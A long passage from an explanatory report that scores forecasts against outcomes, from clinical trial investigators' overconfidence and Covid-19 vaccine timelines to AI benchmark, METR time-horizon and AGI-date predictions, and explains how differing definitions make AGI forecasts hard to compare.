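| Trials checked | 104 | 281 | 536 |
| Average forecast | 60% | 79% | 72% |
| Actually happened | 43% | 43% | 13% |
| Base rate from other trials | 48% | 54% | 27% |
| Investigators' Brier score | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Brier score from always stating the base rate | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

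On this scale, where 1 is worst, investigators did no better than someone who always says 50% at predicting whether the treatment would work, and much worse at predicting recruitment and timing. More than half of them put the chance of full recruitment at 90% or higher. When they thought a trial would probably close on time, it did in 14% of cases.

The base rates are rough. Benjamin and colleagues calculated those for recruitment and timing from thousands of other registered trials. For the main result, they combined the rates at which drugs had historically passed each phase of testing, which isn't quite the same as the rate of statistically significant results. The 27% for timing is also too high because it covers only finished trials. A trial still running two years after its deadline didn't count, whereas the investigators' own trials counted as late as soon as they missed theirs. Even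 this overly optimistic base rate scored far better than the investigators' forecasts.

The investigators did know something about their treatments. When a successful trial was paired at random with a failed one, the investigator of the successful trial had given the higher probability of success about 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 64% for forecasts of recruitment and only 55% for forecasts of timing.

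Part of a Brier score comes from poor calibration, so a reviewer can estimate how much overconfidence worsened the investigators' forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues put that part at 0.064 for the main result, 0.150 for recruitment and 0.406 for timing. Subtracting it leaves scores of roughly 0.19, 0.23 and 0.11. For the main result, 0.19 is clearly better than the base rate's 0.25, so a funder who could correct for overconfidence would learn something by asking investigators whether a treatment will work. That is a best case, since an exact correction requires knowing the outcomes. For timing, 0.11 is about what anyone would have scored by saying 13% for every trial, so asking investigators about the deadline tells the funder almost nothing.

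Some investigators may not have considered that a trial can fail even if the treatment works. Researchers often choose the number of patients so that, if the treatment works as well as they assume, there is an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. An investigator who is certain that her treatment works that well should forecast an 80% chance of success. If she is 60% sure, and a useless treatment has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial by luck, she should forecast 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.025, or 49%. That is very close to the base rate, yet 22% of investigators forecast 90% or more.

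These results call for caution. Only one in six investigators replied, although their trials and publication records looked similar to those of people who did not. Nobody paid the respondents for accuracy, and almost all their answers were multiples of five, which suggests they did not think very hard. The test for timing was strict, since a trial that closed a day late counted as a failure. Some investigators may also have felt they ought to sound confident about their own trial, whatever they privately believed. If so, the survey measures what they say in public, which is also what funders and ethics committees hear.

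Commercial interest explains little of the investigators' optimism, since about three-quarters of the trials had no commercial sponsor.

### Where the missing patients go

Recruitment is the easiest of the three forecasts to trace back to its source. *Projection of participant recruitment to primary care research*, an interview study, gives the example of a family doctor with an interest in back pain. She sees three such patients a week and assumes her four partners each see as many, which makes fifteen. She expects half of them to join, so she promises about seven a week. But patients with back pain come to her because of her interest, and her partners see only one each. The practice has seven such patients a week and will recruit three or four.

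She mistakenly used her own experience as the base rate for everyone else. Other people in the study said investigators anchor on an earlier trial that went well and forget that it had more money. Everyone interviewed thought investigators were generally too optimistic, and several said they were careful to be pessimistic about their own studies.

Hospitals also overestimate how many patients they can recruit. *Accrual to a randomised trial of adjuvant whole brain radiotherapy* compared the estimates of 17 hospitals with their actual recruitment in a trial for melanoma that had spread to the brain. Only four recruited within 50% of their estimate. Hospitals that checked their medical records gave better estimates than those that relied on memory. Most had lowered the number they promised by the time they signed contracts, and these lower figures were closer to actual recruitment, though some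 hospitals still recruited nobody.

The records worked better than memory because they included the patients who did not turn up, which is also why a base rate works better than a plan.

### The first Covid-19 vaccines

Covid-19 vaccines were harder to forecast from base rates. Pfizer's chief executive, the vaccine specialists and the superforecasters all made sizeable errors, but forecasts based on the historical record were even less accurate.

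The specialists' knowledge did help them on one question. Kane and colleagues asked how likely it was that the first large trial would fail to show that a vaccine worked. The specialists' median answer was 40%, and the public's was 55% in both the United States and Canada. The trial succeeded, so the specialists' squared error was 0.16 and the public's was 0.30, worse than the 0.25 for an answer of 50%. Specialists also put the chance that the first widely used vaccine would need the FDA's most serious safety warning at 30%, about half the public's figure.

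The specialists had no such advantage over the public on dates, as the public's median answers were within three months of theirs. But individual answers from the public varied widely, and more than half of respondents named a date for general availability outside the range between the specialists' typical soonest and latest dates. In the United States, 43% named a date earlier than the specialists' soonest or thought that the public could already get a vaccine. The medians agreed because large errors in both directions cancelled out.

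Both groups were too pessimistic about the science as well as the rollout. On average, both expected the first milestone, results from a trial of at least 5,000 people, to take at least nine months, but the FDA authorised a vaccine in less than six. Kane and colleagues point out that news coverage at the time cited dates in early 2021, which were closer to the truth than the specialists' answer.

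Money and overlapping trial phases explain part of the base rate's failure. Another reason is that the base rate was the average development time for one typical vaccine, while the public was waiting for the first of many. When the specialists answered, 3 vaccines had reached the last phase of testing, 8 were in the middle phase and 11 in the first. If each of the leading three had a 60% chance of success, as the specialists' answer implies for the first of them, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would work was 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. The real chance was lower, because most of the vaccines trained the body to recognise the same viral protein and might have failed together, but it was still much higher than the chance for any one vaccine.

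The speed of a vaccine trial also depends on how common the disease is, because researchers have to wait until enough participants fall ill to compare the vaccinated group with the rest. Suppose they need 150 cases, 20,000 participants receive a placebo, and the vaccine prevents every case in the other group. If 0.05% of the placebo group catches the disease each month, there are 10 cases a month and the trial takes 15 months. If 0.5% catches it, there are 100 a month and the trial takes six weeks. No amount of extra money would have shortened the trial as much as the higher infection rate did. A base rate drawn from trials of slow-spreading diseases will therefore overestimate how long a trial takes when the disease is widespread.

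Anyone who wanted to use the outside view well in June 2020 would therefore have needed a different set of cases, such as races between many well-funded teams against a common disease. Hardly any existed, and base rates are limited when there are so few comparable cases. Investigators forecasting trial deadlines, by contrast, had thousands of ordinary cases and ignored them.

### One attempt or many

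Energy experts and trial investigators erred in opposite directions largely because their forecasts depended on different numbers of attempts. A technology's cost falls if anyone working on it succeeds, because rivals copy what works, whereas a trial closes on time only if everything in that one trial goes right.

If ten companies each try a different way of making a cheaper battery, and each has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. An expert who looks for flaws in one design at a time can be right to doubt all ten and still easily end up too pessimistic about the price. A clinical trial investigator, by contrast, has one treatment, one set of hospitals and one deadline, and a rival's success will not bring her any more patients.

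Doctors are also more likely to start trials of treatments they believe in. Suppose a group of doctors each have an idea for a treatment with a 45% chance of working. Half of them guess 30% and half guess 60%, so their average guess is the correct 45%. If only the more hopeful half start trials, the average forecast among registered trials is 60%, although 45% of them will work. Those numbers are close to the 60% and 43% that Benjamin and colleagues found, so investigators could look this optimistic even if doctors in general are not. Surveys that ask wind experts about future electricity costs don't select for optimism in this way.

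The evidence is mixed for the more obvious explanation of investigators' optimism, their personal stake in the outcome. Benjamin and colleagues cite an earlier study of neurology trials in which participating investigators were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts. Both groups tended to make extreme, overconfident forecasts. In another study, cancer specialists showed little skill at predicting trial results. The stake may matter more for the timetable, because the investigator wrote it herself and a funder might have turned her down if she had asked for twice as long.

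The penalties for an unusual forecast also push energy experts toward pessimism and trial investigators toward optimism, in both cases the wrong direction. An energy expert who forecasts an 80% fall in costs risks ridicule from colleagues, while an investigator who tells her funder that the trial has a 13% chance of finishing on time risks losing the grant.

Electrolysers are a rare case where forecasts for the same technology are known to have been both too pessimistic about cost and too optimistic about construction. Meng's comparison covered six technologies, including two kinds of electrolyser. Five of the six were cheaper in 2019 than forecasters had expected, so at least one kind of electrolyser was too. Yet companies that announced new electrolyser plants for 2023 had hardly any of that capacity ready on time.

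## AI progress: how each group's forecasts have scored

Green hydrogen was also a subject of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The specialists are the closest group here to practitioners, although they may study a technology's dangers without building it. Participants answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 questions were known, so the institute could score both groups on the same questions over the same three years.

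### The 2022 tournament

Three of the AI questions were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another was about when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI did so in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute.

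| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat the four questions as yes-or-no, the experts' figures give an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, both far worse than always answering 50%.

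The experts' lead is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. They gave Olympiad gold a probability 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the corresponding ratios for all four outcomes gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but only if the outcomes were independent. They weren't, because the same few language models set the records on all three benchmarks, so anyone who underestimated those models would miss on every one. The tournament also closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought far more money and chips into AI.

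On the climate questions, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

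The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on all six of these questions. They were more accurate where progress was fast and less accurate where it was slow, as we would expect if they were simply more optimistic about technology.

The two groups tied over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring about the same as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

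Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly, though the no-change rule would have done very badly on the AI questions. Taking the median of many people's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule and no evidence that they beat trend extension.

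The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term views to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' scores and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

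### People who expected fast progress

A survey by the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, attracted a very different group, mostly junior practitioners and keen followers of the field who already believed that AI was moving fast. It collected forecasts of AI in 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had seen it on X or in the publication's newsletter. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

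| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Best score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

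On every benchmark, the median forecast was closer to the actual result than the starting score was, though only by about two points on SWE-bench Verified. Two forecasts were almost exact. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, partly because some respondents wrongly thought companies would avoid publishing a high hacking score because it would draw scrutiny.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but their forecasts were no more accurate. One year of results couldn't show whose view of the next twenty years was more accurate.

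Respondents did less well on questions about danger and money. OpenAI rates how risky its models are in several areas, and the survey asked whether it would raise each rating in 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time.

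The biggest miss was on revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together to reach $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and they reached $30.4 billion. Roughly half of the miss came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true figure in December 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The other half came from underestimating growth. Respondents forecast that revenue would grow 3.4 times, and it grew about 4.8 times from the correct starting figure.

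They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share rose only from about 0.4% to about 0.6%, even though the companies' income had grown nearly fivefold in a year.

### The expert panel and the Riemann hypothesis

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys planned to run for three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, people working in the AI industry, economists and researchers at policy think tanks.

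The institute corrected one of its most widely quoted results. It had first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days. But the survey had asked each person what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. That share isn't the scenario's probability, just as someone who is sure that a party will win 23% of the vote may think it has no chance of winning the election. The institute now reports that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

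The four kinds of expert gave much the same answers. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The panel shows little sign that economists are more sceptical of AI than the other experts, or industry staff more optimistic, despite their reputations.

The second round also asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each have a $1 million prize. The median expert put the probability at 60% by 2040. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

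That doesn't show that 60% was a bad forecast, and its score of 0.16 is respectable. The most optimistic quarter of the experts had said at least 81%, and the least optimistic quarter 30% or less. The event was 2.7 times as likely under a forecast of 81% as under one of 30%, so a reader who had trusted both equally should now favor the optimist by about 73 to 27, a real shift but far from certainty.

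The date is more informative, because the proof came only 14 months after the survey closed and the forecast covered about fifteen years. With a constant annual chance, a forecast of 60% by 2040 would imply about a 7% chance of a solution in those 14 months, a forecast of 81% about 12%, and a forecast of 30% about 3%. Most panelists probably expected the chance to rise as AI improved, so their figures for the early months would have been lower. Still, as with the 9% forecast for the Covid-19 vaccine, one surprise can't establish that a forecaster's probabilities are too low. That takes several surprises in the same direction on questions that don't all depend on the same thing.

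A second mathematics question also went against the cautious majority. Only 23% of the experts, and 6% of the public, predicted that AI would reach the ceiling of FrontierMath by the end of 2030. In September 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen*. The wording of the panel's question may not match that declaration exactly, and the same advance in mathematical reasoning produced both surprises, so they are hardly independent evidence.

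### METR's task time horizon

The panel has also forecast METR's task time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. METR pays skilled people to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each system's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

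Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which METR writes as h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1 and the 50% horizon is four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour.

A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long the AI system works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across tasks of that length, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The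 human times come from people new to the project, so a "two-hour task" might take an experienced employee much less time.

The measure is weakest for long tasks, which now matter most. The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

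These problems affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every human time were twice its true value, every horizon would be too, and the growth rate would stay the same.

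A steady doubling time on METR's chart can also hide a change in how fast AI systems are improving. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

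### How the horizon forecasts turned out

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked for the longest 80% horizon that any system would reach by the end of the year, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate it would reach 3.45 hours by the end of December, almost exactly the median forecasts of the experts and superforecasters.

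But growth had already sped up. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was above the public's forecast for the whole year and within half an hour of the other two forecasts.

METR published its next big update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It used a new set of tasks, many of them much longer than before. Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026) reports that the best models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

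Faisal gives no success rate for that figure. If it is the usual 50% and a working week is 40 hours, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 10 hours when β is 1, or about 7 hours when β is 0.8. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% for September, made by converting scores on other benchmarks into METR's units. So the panel's medians were too low by a factor of two to eight, although the panel was forecasting only eight months ahead.

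The same panelists also forecast when a system would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. On the converted estimate, AI passed eight hours within months of the survey. Together, the experts' two answers also imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 takes only 1.2 doublings, or about one every three years, whereas the horizon had never taken much more than seven months to double. The IEA's solar projections had a similar flaw.

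The superforecasters expected the eight-hour mark two years before the experts did, though in 2022 they had been the more cautious group about AI. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, they also raised their forecast of AI's effect on society about twice as much as the experts raised theirs. The panel's superforecasters aren't necessarily the people who took part in 2022, but the change is in the direction we would expect from forecasters who learn from their scores.

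Trend models also missed the acceleration. One research team measured the length of tasks AI could do without writing out its reasoning, and fitted a trend to data from 2019 to April 2026. Its median forecast was that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the new model's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15–40 minutes, so the end-of-decade forecast more or less came true within the year.

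### Benchmarks against real work

Naam thinks all of these forecasts predict the wrong thing. He compared data that OpenAI and Google had published on their employees' use of AI with the horizons that benchmark scores imply for the same models. At 80% success, the horizon on employees' real tasks was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons implied by benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The gap had also widened since June.

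This is serious evidence, and OpenAI itself has reported that its models do worse on the tasks employees assign them than on METR's original ones. But it doesn't prove METR's chart wrong. The chart measures capability on self-contained tasks with clear tests of success. Naam's data are closer to deployment, where an employee may ask for something vague or impossible, an objection Naam discusses. An employee who knows the project will also finish in minutes what takes a newcomer an hour.

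METR's update includes some messier tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are still too few of these tasks to establish a trend.

### Individuals who published their scores

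Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR and came third in the AI Digest survey, published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. The longest 50% horizon at the time was about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance to less than 15 hours and a 20% chance to more than 40.

Seven weeks later Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, withdrew her January forecast. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. She now guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December. METR's "working week" in November is about 40 hours. If that was a 50% horizon, it was at the upper edge of her January range and less than half of her March guess, so the revision may have gone too far. The comparison is rough because the year isn't over and the November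 tasks differ from those she had in mind.

Other METR staff did not expect faster progress. In an informal poll, ten of them put the chance that the 50% horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026 at 29% on average.

Cotra also forecast whether AI would do ten particular tasks by the end of the year, giving five of them an 80% chance and five a 20% chance. In August she graded these forecasts in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), and concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, and had probably made a passable visual novel. It had not clearly organised a child's birthday party or made a coherent four-minute film. Among the harder tasks, AI was nowhere near organising a wedding, but she thought it had in effect produced mathematics worthy of a top journal, if perhaps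 not the written paper.

Three of the five likely tasks and one of the five unlikely ones are done, with more than four months to go. If her probabilities were perfectly calibrated, four likely tasks and one unlikely one would be expected by the end of December. Her probabilities look about right, although she judged herself too cautious. Two AI models did much of the checking, and one at first counted the film as done. When asked for examples, the models could find only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

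Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and the forecaster Eli Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026 their preliminary estimate was 75%.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to research progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They relied on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and near the bottom of that range the lead would shrink or vanish. Naam finds that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by more than 100 times. Progress could be behind the scenario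 on benchmarks, far behind it on everyday work and ahead of it on research speed at the same time.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He predicted that computing power and better algorithms would together multiply the effective computing behind AI about tenfold a year, and that investment would head towards a trillion dollars. Effective computing has grown at roughly that rate, and spending has exceeded his forecast. He wrongly predicted that freely available models would fade; by mid-2026 the best Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the leaders. He also expected AI revenue to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but the highest count in March was about $60 billion. With three months left, his forecast was too high by a factor of about 1.7, while the AI Digest respondents had been too low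 by a factor of 1.9 for 2025. The deadline for his main claim, that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, is still a year away.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich and his colleagues, has the longest record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next year, which are graded in the following edition. According to the State of AI Report (2026), 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partly right predictions get half credit.

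Through the 2024 edition, predictions about what companies would build and sell scored highest, at 75% with half credit, followed by research predictions at 63%. Hardware scored 44%, and investment and geopolitics scored 38% each, with only four predictions in each of those two topics. Many of the predictions that missed came true later. For example, a 2023 prediction that somebody would spend over $1 billion training one model failed within its year but came true soon after.

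The team grades its own predictions, as Kurzweil did, but it publishes the original wording and a reason for each grade, so readers can dispute them. Its 48% hit rate is hard to interpret because it gives no probabilities. That rate would be excellent for events with a 20% chance and poor for events with a 70% chance, and the team says it prefers to predict unlikely events.

### What is missing on executives

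None of these exercises scores executives as a group. The tournament compared superforecasters with specialists, and LEAP's industry members are mostly employees. The best available comparison is an informal one by Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored several groups' forecasts against progress over the previous 18 months. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what leaders promise within six months happens in six to eighteen.

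Todd has a stake in the result, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030 and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. He does, however, also score his own forecasts as too slow. A larger problem is that 18 months of unusually fast progress will make the most optimistic group look more accurate than it is, as the solar boom did with Greenpeace.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which follows 12 prominent claims, gives a less flattering tally. By August 2026, five had a verdict and only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. Three of the four misses came from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Tesla, including the claim about AI writing 90% of code. Like Keenable's list, this is a selected sample, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence of how often executives are right.

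Todd's assessment and the ledger's can both be correct for the same forecast. Something promised in six months that takes eighteen misses any strict deadline, and the error is 200% of the lead time. The LEAP experts who expected the eight-hour horizon in 2030 were wrong by about four years, but they were forecasting about four years ahead, so their error is only about 90%. A predicted event can't happen before the forecast is made, so a forecast that is too late can be off by at most 100% of its lead time, while the error has no limit if the forecast is too early. Measured in months, the company leaders were closer than the LEAP experts.

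A fair test would ask executives and everyone else for probabilities on the same questions. The nearest substitute is LEAP's early industry group, in which 20 of 76 people worked for one of five leading AI companies. Industry members as a whole gave much the same forecasts as economists and academics, and the median expert expected far less progress than the companies' leaders had publicly predicted. No published data can show whether those leaders know something their colleagues in the industry don't or are simply speaking for the company.

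## How to read AI forecasts that disagree

In September 2026 the president of OpenAI said he believed human-level AI, or AGI, had arrived. That spring, the median expert on the LEAP panel had expected it in 2050. Some of the 24-year gap is real disagreement about the future, and some of it disappears once a reader checks what each person was forecasting, because nearly everyone who puts a date on AGI defines it differently.

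### Dates and definitions

| Forecaster | Date | What has to happen | Forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Already here | No fixed test; AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" | September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2027 | AI is better than people "in almost everything" | 2025 |
| AI Futures Project | 35–65% chance before 2028 | AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2026 |
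| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Late 2028 to late 2029 | A system has all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | October 2026 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | By 2030 | Models do things that people cannot | 2025 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Spring 2026 |
| LEAP experts | 2050, if before 2100 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Spring 2026 |

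No outcome could show that Brockman was wrong about AGI at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when journalists asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

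Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, brought his date forward during 2026, from three to five years away in June to two to three in October, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese article about his Wall Street Journal interview. The middle of his range moved from mid-2030 to about April 2029. The driverless-car executives, by contrast, were still predicting a five-year wait four years after they started. The dates for Altman and Amodei come from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*. Both made these remarks in 2025, before the advances of 2026.

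The panel's definition is much more exact. An AI system counts as AGI if it is on sale, costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human work, and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and in what year they would agree. The median expert put the chance at 80% and, if it happens, gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

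The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts a series of milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which makes it the closest of these to what others call AGI. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The 35–65% in the table is their range for Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

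### Matching the questions

Some of these forecasts are conditional, so their dates need adjusting before they can be compared. The panel's years apply only if AGI comes before 2100. Multiplying the panel's probabilities by its 80% chance of that happening gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance therefore reaches 50% nearer 2057 than 2050. These figures are rough because the 80% and the years are medians of separate answers.

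The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If a forecaster gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 on that assumption, a reader who accepts that figure but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out by then should put the chance at 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. Lifland and colleagues are calling for such a slowdown, so their date could turn out wrong if people believe the forecast and slow development.

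Forecasters also quote different points of the same distribution. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%. A critic who says in 2028 that this person wrongly "predicted 2027" would be overlooking that the forecast gave that year only a 20% chance.

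Even two accounts of one person's views can differ. In the Chinese article, Hassabis's definition of AGI requires all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, while Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes human-level cognition across "a broad range of abilities". AI could meet the looser definition years before the stricter one. The Forecasting Research Institute's own report is also inconsistent, since a footnote describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

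Most of the disagreement remains after these corrections. The AI Futures Project estimates a 35–65% chance of something like AGI by the end of 2027, while the panel's experts estimate about a 20% chance by 2039.

### Separating capability from use

The panel counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale at an acceptable price, whereas a Superhuman AI Researcher could exist inside one company without the public knowing. If an hour of human work costs $60, a system that does the same work for $400 fails the panel's test. The panelists also have to agree that the system qualifies, which could take years.

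Suppose a laboratory builds AI in 2030 that can do every office job. It starts selling the system in 2032, the price falls far enough in 2034, and most of the panel accepts that it is AGI in 2035. Someone who forecast the capability for 2030 and someone who answered the panel's question with 2035 would both be right.

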